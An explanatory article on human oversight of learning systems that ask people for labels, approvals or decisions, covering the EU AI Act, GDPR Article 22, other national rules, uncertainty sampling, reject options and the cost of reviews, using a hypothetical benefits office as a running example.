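# Human oversight of machine-learning systems that ask people for feedback: requirements, tests and evidence

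## Humans in the loop of a learning system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Organisations use it where an error could damage someone's health or deprive them of a job or income. Usually, when the system produces an output, a person accepts or replaces it. Engineers, officials and salespeople call this having a "human in the loop". Many of these systems also learn from people, so a person who checks an output may also be supplying data for the system's next round of training.

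### What a model is and what it asks for

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set the parameters through training rather than writing the rule by hand. They collect examples of inputs paired with the right outputs. Then they repeatedly run the inputs through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Using the trained model on new inputs is called inference. Everything the model has learned about the task, including any mistakes, came from the examples.

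A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims. For each claim, a model processes the form and the attached records (income, rent, household size) and suggests "grant" or "refuse" to a caseworker. The caseworker accepts or overrides the suggestion, and the office sends the caseworker's decision to the claimant. The model's suggestion is wrong on 100 of the claims (10%), meaning that it differs from the result of applying the benefit rules properly to the true facts. Some of these 100 suggestions would refuse money to people who qualify, and the rest would pay people who do not. Nobody in the office knows in advance which suggestions are wrong. From time to time, the office retrains the model on the caseworkers' decisions, treating each one as the correct output for its claim.

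That retraining is a case of training on human feedback, which covers any training in which people's responses determine what the model is trained to do. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) lists labels, demonstrations, corrections, rankings and evaluations as forms these responses can take. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, commonly go through a stage of such training, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they preferred. *VILOD* (2025), a thesis on labelling objects in images, describes workflows similar to the benefits office's, in which a model proposes preliminary labels, human annotators correct them, and the model learns from the corrections. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023), a catalogue of ways to build such systems,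 includes a pattern for capturing users' corrections while they work. It also warns that human labelers, like machines, make errors. The benefits office is exposed to such errors because an accepted suggestion enters the training data as the truth whether or not the caseworker opened the file.

A query is a learning system's request to a person for a label, a preference, a decision or an approval. A label is the correct output for one input. For example, the office might send an experienced caseworker an old claim with no suggestion attached and ask how it should have been decided. In active learning, where the system chooses which examples people label, it mainly sends cases on which the model is uncertain. To give a preference, a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. Preferences suit tasks with no single correct output, such as drafting a letter that explains a refusal.

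When a system requests a decision, it makes no choice itself and hands the whole case to a person. This is called deferral, and the office might use it for claims with foreign income records that the model handles badly. When a system requests approval, it has already made a choice but needs a person to approve it before it takes effect. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, ask their users for approval during a task.

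An answer can move from one category to another. A caseworker who clicks "accept" gives an approval that settles what happens to one claimant, and the office later uses the same click as a label when it retrains the system.

### Two roles under one name

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define "human in the loop" as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by "providing feedback, validating output, making decisions, or labeling data". This matches common usage, and it covers both a student paid to draw boxes around cars and a doctor who can stop a treatment. The student's good answers improve a later version of a model, and the student needs no power over what the current version does. The doctor checks a system's output and can stop the treatment, which protects today's patient even if the system never learns from the episode.

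*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the confusion of these roles. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", and the paper argues that mentioning a human somewhere in the process makes a product sound safe without explaining what the human does. Learning loops, it says, "are not designed to provide oversight". Whenever the phrase "human in the loop" appears, the paper proposes asking whether the human is involved during training or inference and, if during inference, what effect the human has and what evidence shows it.

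They are right on that last point, but less convincing when they claim that systems which learn interactively from people are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. That may be true of the research systems they have in mind, where a user steers a model through repeated rounds of feedback, but slower feedback loops also exist. Mitchell and colleagues point out that language-model systems commonly train on human feedback, and that users' approvals of an agent's actions can be used in further training. The benefits office is one of these slower loops, and its caseworkers hold both roles at once.

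Natarajan and colleagues sort the systems differently, by who is in charge. In one of their examples, a system recommends videos, people flag inappropriate ones, and the system considers the flags when deciding what to show. In another, a physician prescribes oral steroids for knee pain in a patient with diabetes, and a system suggests reconsidering. The physician may answer that the pain is acute and comes first, or may change the prescription. They would reserve "human in the loop" for the video example and call the clinical one "AI-in-the-loop", since the physician's work would exist without the machine. This distinction affects testing. The recommender can be judged mostly by its accuracy, but a test of the clinical system needs to show whether patients do better when the physician has it than without it.

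The benefits office is harder to classify. The caseworker formally makes the decision, so the office resembles the clinic. But the same paper classes fraud detection, in which a system flags transactions and humans confirm the flags, as automation with a human in the loop, and the office's procedure is nearly the same. If caseworkers accept almost every suggestion without looking, the model controls the outcome, whatever their formal role. Who is in control is therefore partly an empirical question, which depends on how often people override the model and whether they override the right suggestions.

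Institutions also involve a person so that someone is accountable for mistakes, a motive that has little to do with information or checking. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes the trust that comes from knowing somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to prevent it. This incentive works only if the person can prevent the mistake. A caseworker whose name is on 1,000 decisions is held responsible for the wrong ones even if the office allowed only two minutes per file, which may be too little time to catch them.

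### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace today's use of "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where people had different ideas of what the human was for.

The loop was originally an engineering concept. Sensors report the state of a machine, a controller works out a correction, actuators carry it out, and the sensors report again. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a review of artificial intelligence, completed for NASA by M. J. Pedelty in 1965, that divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues reproduce a later drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-workers, in which the loop extends to an operator who can monitor, take over or reprogram the machine.

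In aviation, the pilot's job is to prevent harm when the automation does something unintended. Writers on cockpit automation distinguished information about what the aircraft is doing from control over it, because a pilot can have either without the other. In 1991 Charles Billings described "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement and so maintains some awareness of what the machine is about to do. On-screen approval requests descend from that idea, but they do not guarantee the same awareness.

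In the weapons debate, "human in the loop" came to mean that a human must authorise the action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, classified robotic weapons by the human's role in using force. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can act unless an operator overrides it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human input. The report counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is very limited. A footnote quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, as saying that oversight would fail "if the human operator were merely a rubber stamp". For the benefits office, rubber-stamping means approving suggestions without a check that could catch the wrong ones.

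Machine learning added the role of the human as a source of data. In active learning and related methods, a person answers questions so that the model improves, and has no duty to prevent anything. The three roles now fall to a single user. According to Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that long use of AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them, this user must prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and may also be generating training data.

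DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would give up the phrase "human in the loop", at least for military policy. One of his reasons is that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering the car and switching the system on, but is on the loop, watching, if it includes only the control of speed and distance. Another reason is that the phrase sets no minimum for how much the human must do. His subject is targeting, but both objections also apply fairly well to the benefits office. If the loop covers a single claim, the caseworker is in it and has the final say, but if it covers retraining, the caseworker supplies labels and may have no say in what the next version of the model does.

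### What counts as oversight

A more exact vocabulary came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science conference centre in Germany, from 29 June to 4 July 2025. The participants were specialists in AI, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the organisers' report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives a short definition of oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to sufficiently mitigate risks.

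*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of the seminar, gives the fuller working definition. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

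In this definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the job to somebody and trained them for it, so a caseworker who notices a strange refusal by chance is not part of an oversight arrangement. Intervening takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. The word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open, and the seminar's legal working group accepted that setting one needs a normative judgment about how much harm is tolerable. The participants also distinguished oversight from training and good design, which are necessary for it.

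Gaube and colleagues divide the activity into at least three layers. Real-time oversight checks single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient or a caseworker reviews a claim. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the work around it, for example when a developer notices that a model's performance has drifted and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. They define this monitoring as real-time too, but their example, a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining, seems much slower.

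Retraining can therefore be part of oversight, which seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues, but it counts only when someone is examining what the system does. The benefits office's analysts monitor and intervene if they compare refusals across groups of claimants, find a pattern they cannot justify and retrain the model to remove it. A script that retrains the model every quarter on whatever the caseworkers clicked gives it feedback without anyone overseeing it.

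The layers consist of roles, and one person can fill several. The radiologist in the paper uses the diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports odd patterns to the people responsible for the system. A caseworker likewise uses the model to process the day's claims while guarding against its mistakes, and the two jobs compete for the same time.

The paper gives three answers to what would make this safeguard effective, each more demanding than the last. The least demanding is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the benefits office, caseworkers would have to be able to decide claims themselves when the software goes down or when a type of claim arrives that the model was never trained on. They would need to recognize when to take over and to have kept the skill to decide claims.

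Detecting errors requires more of the caseworker, because the system appears to be working normally. The caseworker has to find wrong suggestions among correct ones and override them. This works only if the error is visible in the file, the caseworker can recognise it, and the override has an effect. The caseworker also has to resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output even when the available evidence contradicts it.

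Synergy is the most demanding sense. It requires the caseworker to override wrong suggestions and leave correct ones alone, well enough that person and model together do better than either would alone. The caseworker's own errors therefore count too. A suspicious caseworker who overrides freely may correct many of the 100 claims that the model got wrong but spoil even more of the 900 that it got right, leaving claimants worse off overall.

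Combining humans with AI also seldom improves on both. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but improved in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two when the AI alone outperformed the humans, and better when it did not. Granting or refusing a claim is a decision task, so the office has reason to find out how often its caseworkers err without the model. Its records of accepted and overridden suggestions do not contain this figure.

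## What laws and frameworks require

Whether the benefits office needs a caseworker in the process depends partly on the law. In the European Union, the relevant laws are the AI Act, which puts duties on the organisations that build and use certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects individuals against some automated decisions. Much of the vocabulary comes from several voluntary frameworks that preceded the AI Act.

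### Voluntary frameworks

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight, and the group described three ways to organise oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every one of the system's decision cycles, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide whether and when to use it.

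By these definitions, caseworkers in the benefits office are in the loop, analysts who compare refusals across groups of claimants are on the loop, and a director who can withdraw the model from disability claims is in command. "On the loop" is broader here than in Human Rights Watch's classification of weapons because it also covers the design stage. Under the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

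After a pilot phase and fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). An organisation first ticks whether its system is self-learning or autonomous and which of three kinds of human oversight it has. It later states whether it took any specific oversight and control measures to reflect this. That question has no follow-up, so an office could truthfully answer yes after one meeting about retraining. An answer that named the person who checks caseworkers' decisions before they become training data would be more useful. Other questions cover training for overseers, a stop button and procedures against over-reliance, but none under this requirement covers people who reject correct outputs.

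The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The revised principles call for safeguards that include a capacity for human agency and oversight. They also call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists outcomes for an organisation to work towards, several of which concern oversight. The organisation should define who does what when people and AI systems work together, and should check that operators are proficient with the system. It should also define, assess and document its oversight processes, and give someone responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Assessment is important here because it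 implies finding out whether the oversight works, but the framework sets no pass mark for it.

None of these texts legally binds the benefits office on its own. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's list is a self-assessment tool, and the group states that its members do not guarantee that a system assessed with it is compliant. The OECD recommendation is a political commitment by governments, and the NIST framework is voluntary. These texts can still become binding indirectly, for example if a government writes the NIST framework into a procurement contract.

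### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first group consists of AI systems that are products covered by EU legislation listed in Annex I, or safety components of those products, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Some medical devices are in this group. The second group consists of systems with uses listed in Annex III, which include public authorities' assessments of whether people qualify for essential benefits. The benefits office's model belongs to this second group.

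The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service, from the deployer, who uses it. If the office bought its model from a software company, the company would be the provider and the office the deployer. An office that built its own model would be both.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the system stays in the high-risk group even if the caseworker has the final say. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft's reasoning is that human involvement cannot change the purpose and area for which a system is intended, so it has no effect on classification. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.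 They were still drafts in late July 2026, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The Commission's reading fits Annex III, which is a list of uses. But in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, the exception for systems that look for patterns in people's past decisions depends partly on "proper human review". Another exception covers preparatory tasks. The office could probably use neither, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and judging eligibility from someone's income and household data almost certainly counts as profiling.

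### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online version of the Act's article on human oversight, has five paragraphs and includes the amendments of July 2026.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The duty therefore starts at the design stage, well before a caseworker sees a claim. A system that displays "refuse" and hides the income records behind four menus could fail this requirement even if its caseworkers are diligent.

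Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is thus a backstop to those requirements, and the Act's risk-management rules follow the same order. Article 9, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that sold the office a carelessly built model and relied on caseworkers to correct its errors would be reversing that order.

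Paragraph 2 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions require caseworkers to check each file, accepting suggestions without opening the files arguably fits that definition. The provider would then have to plan for this behaviour from the start.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that shows the evidence against a suggested refusal, or identify a daily limit on claims per caseworker for the office to apply. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, along with the accuracy the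 deployer can expect.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | An example from the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that the model handles foreign income badly, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
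| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Know that a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong suggestion |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "refuse, 80%" is an estimate of the chance that refusal is correct |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grant a claim that the model suggested refusing |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt | Stop all suggestions while staff decide claims by hand |

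The provider has to enable all this, but the list sets no minimum rate at which the caseworker must catch wrong suggestions. Point (b) looks especially weak because it requires awareness of automation bias, and someone can know about a bias and still have it. The Act leaves it rather unclear how far the provider and the deployer are each responsible for that bias. The list also names over-reliance but not the opposite error of needlessly overriding correct suggestions. Only the general requirements to understand the system and interpret its output are relevant to that error.

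Article 14 does not require a human to decide every case. Point (d) gives overseers the power to override an output "in any particular situation", and they can hold that power over thousands of outputs that they never open. The benefits office might let the model grant straightforward claims automatically while a small team monitors the results and can reverse any of them. This could satisfy Article 14 if the level of oversight matched the risk.

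Paragraph 5 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log who these people were. Paragraph 5 does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, which affects how useful the second check is.

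The two-person rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum systems, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 separately bars police who search recorded footage from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. How much this protects people depends on how "solely" is interpreted, which has also caused difficulties in data-protection law.

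### The office's own duties, and the feedback loop

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out the deployer's obligations. The office must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A caseworker who needs a manager's signature for every override, but not for acceptances, has limited authority. The article does not mention time. Allowing two minutes per file arguably deprives a caseworker of necessary support, but the office could answer that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures.

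Article 26 also requires the office to follow the system's instructions for use and monitor its operation. If the office has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider (or distributor) and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before introducing the system, it must inform the caseworkers and their representatives. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

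Because the office is a public body, Article 27 also requires it to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how the office will implement human oversight, and the office must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Describing the oversight process could prompt useful questions about staffing, but a description does not show that the process catches errors.

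Retraining is also subject to *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after the provider has placed them on the market or put them into service. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The office's retraining can create such a loop if, for example, caseworkers have accepted refusals that the system wrongly suggested for people with irregular incomes.

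The rule's scope is less certain. It refers to biased outputs, and random errors across claimants may not count as bias, although they enter the training data in the same way. "Continue to learn" also fits a system that updates itself every day better than one that the office retrains occasionally. The rule's purpose seems to cover both, since occasional retraining also carries a bias forward, though more slowly.

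Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. Providers can specify planned changes at the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, and must list those changes in the instructions for use. A deployer that retrains the model outside such a plan could become responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it.

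### When the duties apply

None of these AI Act duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the article, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

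The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise and assess compliance were late, which made the burden heavier than expected. The benefits office may have even longer, because the European Commission's draft guidelines give public authorities and their providers until 2 August 2030 to comply for certain systems already in use.

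The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 and the feedback-loop rule unchanged but weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the published law. Overseers must still meet Article 26's stricter requirement of competence and training, so the office cannot use the weaker literacy rule to excuse an untrained caseworker.

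Another amendment could affect Article 14 itself, but only for Annex I products. Where product legislation already gives equivalent or better protection, the Commission can limit how far specific requirements apply, including those on oversight. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

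Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly meets this test. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

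Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation may be able to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Suppose an office has a caseworker click "accept" on every file the model processes. Read literally, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the claimant loses the article's protections even though nobody has reviewed the decision. An organisation that wants to avoid the article therefore has an incentive to add a caseworker, but not to give them enough time to check the files.

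European data-protection authorities wrote in their revised 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, and that a token gesture does not count as oversight. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements are sensible, but the guidelines do not bind the courts, and an outsider can rarely see how a reviewer worked.

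On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores predicting whether people would meet their payment obligations. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. One argument against applying Article 22 was that SCHUFA only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. On a narrower reading, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA because it granted no loans, and the bank would have been unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

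The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and it concerned a score passed from one company to another. Its reasoning still seems to apply to the benefits office. If caseworkers draw strongly on the model's suggestion, a claimant could argue that the suggestion, not the caseworker's click, was the real decision.

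The acceptance rate alone would not prove this. The model is right on 900 of the 1,000 claims, so a perfect reviewer would accept 90% of its suggestions. A rate of 99% would be more suspicious, because the reviewer must have accepted at least 90 of the 100 wrong suggestions. But someone would have to decide the claims again properly to know that the model was wrong on 100 of them.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can make further regulations on what qualifies. The test against token reviewers is therefore now in UK statute, while in the EU it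 exists only in guidelines and by inference from SCHUFA. In other respects UK law became more permissive, and it now allows most significant decisions to be solely automated, provided that people receive information and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit claims contain.

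### Two rules from outside Europe

Canada requires a human to make the decision in some cases, which Article 14 does not. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued by the Treasury Board of Canada in 2019, binds most federal departments. It requires a department to assess its system's likely impact and place it on one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels can issue decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. A department therefore could not let a high-impact model grant or refuse benefits claims while a team watches. As with other rules of this kind, a department could still evade the requirement, because a caseworker who accepts every model output is formally making the final decision.

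California's privacy regulator tried to define the human's part more exactly in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, finalised in 2025. The regulations cover businesses that use such technology for significant decisions about people, in areas such as employment and lending. A business falls outside these rules if its human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have to comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations do not apply to a public benefits office, but their definition is among the more useful ones here because it includes what the reviewer does with the file, while Article 14 mostly covers what the reviewer is able to do.

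### What this means for the benefits office

Once the AI Act's duties apply to it, the benefits office will need caseworkers who understand the model's weaknesses, can interpret its suggestions correctly and have real authority to override them. Someone, not necessarily a caseworker, must be able to halt the system. Managers must train and support these people, monitor the model's performance and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. The software company must have built the system to make all this possible and documented how. Under the GDPR, the office already needs either meaningful involvement by a caseworker or both a legal basis for automating the decision and safeguards for the claimant.

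The AI Act and the GDPR leave out much of the practical detail. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for "effectively", and neither law sets a minimum time per file or a share of wrong suggestions that caseworkers must catch. Technical standards may eventually fill in some of this. For now, an office whose caseworkers catch 10 of the 100 wrong suggestions and one whose caseworkers catch 90 could both show that they have trained staff, a working override button and a completed impact assessment.

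The rules are even less detailed on the caseworkers' other role, supplying training data. The AI Act requires suitable data and, for systems that continue to learn, measures against biased feedback loops. It does not settle whether the office may treat a caseworker's acceptance of the system's output as a correct label when nobody opened the file.

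## How a learning system decides when to ask a person

In the benefits office described so far, a caseworker sees every claim. Checking everything is expensive, so an organisation may let the system decide the easier cases and ask a person only about the rest. The rule that picks those cases limits what oversight can achieve, because even an excellent caseworker cannot correct a wrong decision on a claim they never see.

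A system can ask people for labels in order to learn, picking the cases whose labels should improve the model most. It can also ask for the sake of safety, picking the cases in which its own output is likely to be wrong so that a person can step in before the output takes effect. Most rules for either purpose start from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outputs, but a rule for learning and a rule for safety can pick different cases.

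### Querying to learn

The classic method of active learning is uncertainty sampling. Developers train a model on a few labelled examples and apply it to the unlabelled ones. A person labels the few it is least certain about, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) tested this on about 319,000 news headlines, with ten categories that each covered less than 0.5% of them. Random sampling works badly for such rare categories. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, 500 random texts will usually include none. Uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed for a given level of effectiveness by a factor of up to 500.

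There are three common measures of uncertainty. In their definitions, P(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to output y in case x, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's two most probable outputs.

- Least confidence picks the case with the lowest P(y₁|x).
- Margin picks the case with the smallest P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x).
- Entropy picks the case with the largest −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summed over all outputs.

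With two possible outputs, all three put the cases in the same order, and the case nearest 50% comes first. With three or more they can disagree. Suppose the office's model could also suggest a partial grant:

| Claim | Full grant | Partial grant | Refuse | Margin | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1.05 |

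Margin picks claim A, where the two most likely outcomes are almost tied. Least confidence picks B, whose top probability is the lowest, and entropy picks C, where the uncertainty is spread across all three outcomes.

The choice between these methods often matters little. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% with random selection and 63.4% with either least confidence or margin. This is compatible with the 500-fold saving Lewis and Gale found, because they measured labels saved rather than accuracy gained and their categories were very rare, but an ordinary task probably won't save as much.

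All three measures can be unreliable because they depend on the model's own probabilities, which early on come from very few examples. Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single model underestimates its true uncertainty. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), which compares eight strategies for finding rare documents, warns that a biased starting set may distort the probabilities. If the office's first labelled claims included none from self-employed people, the model might be confidently wrong about such claims and never ask for the labels that would correct it.

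### Where the two purposes diverge

Suppose eligibility for some claims depends on whether the claimant lives with a partner, which the file doesn't show, and the model estimates a 50% chance of eligibility. More labels will not help, because claims with identical files have different right answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "ambiguity rejection" for a model declining to answer such cases. A system that queries to be safe should send all these claims to a caseworker, who can phone the claimant, but it should rarely ask about them if its aim is to learn.

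Least-confidence sampling would keep choosing the partner claims anyway. A method called BALD is designed to avoid this by estimating how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters. It runs each case through the network several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and selects the cases on which the runs disagree most. Every run should return roughly 50% on the partner claims, so BALD should not select them.

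A label can also be valuable for training when the claim itself may not need review. For example, the model may be 93% sure about each of several hundred similar claims from seasonal workers. A few labels could settle how to treat the whole group, but a 7% risk of error on any one claim may not justify a review. The office could also label claims it closed years ago to train the model, but that would not protect anyone whose claim is pending.

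### The reject option

A model with a reject option can decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied the idea for character recognition in 1957, and a 1970 paper presented what is now called Chow's rule. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The expected loss from answering is the probability that the model's answer, y₁, is wrong, so the model should reject a case x when 1 − P(y₁|x) > c.

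Chow's rule requires the penalties for errors and rejections and the true probabilities, but a real model only has estimates of the probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that the rule is inappropriate in that case, and prefer a threshold based on the model's measured error rates. The rule also assigns a fixed penalty to rejection, regardless of who receives the case or how well they handle it.

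Developers can apply a threshold to an existing model or train a model to abstain. For language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage of abstention training to better answers and little to better decisions about when to abstain. An office that buys a model "trained to know its limits" should therefore compare it with a plain threshold on the same model.

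### When a review is worth its cost

The office can only grant or refuse, so the value of a review is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that the suggestion is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and k the cost of a review. The caseworker accepts a share m of wrong suggestions (the miss rate) and overrides a share f of correct ones (the false-override rate). A later section explains how to measure m and f.

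Without a review, the expected cost is pL. With one, the wrong suggestions that the caseworker accepts cost pmL, the correct ones that the caseworker overrides cost (1 − p)fL, and the review itself costs k. Asking pays when the errors it prevents are worth more than the errors it adds plus the caseworker's time:

p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)fL + k

Solving for p gives a threshold of (f + k/L) / (1 − m + f).

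If L = 20 and k = 1, a wrong decision counts as much as 20 reviews. A perfect reviewer (m = 0, f = 0) is then worth asking when p, the probability that the system's suggestion is wrong, is above 5%. This is Chow's rule with c = k/L. If the reviewer misses half of the wrong suggestions (m = 0.5) and overrides 2% of the correct ones (f = 0.02), the threshold rises to about 13.5%. If m = 1, asking is never worthwhile because the reviewer misses every wrong suggestion.

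The model is wrong on 10% of the office's 1,000 claims, so having the second reviewer check every claim loses money. The reviewer catches 50 errors, which saves 1,000, but the reviews cost 1,000 and the 18 correct suggestions the reviewer wrongly changes cost another 360. The office gains only if it can pick out the riskier claims for review.

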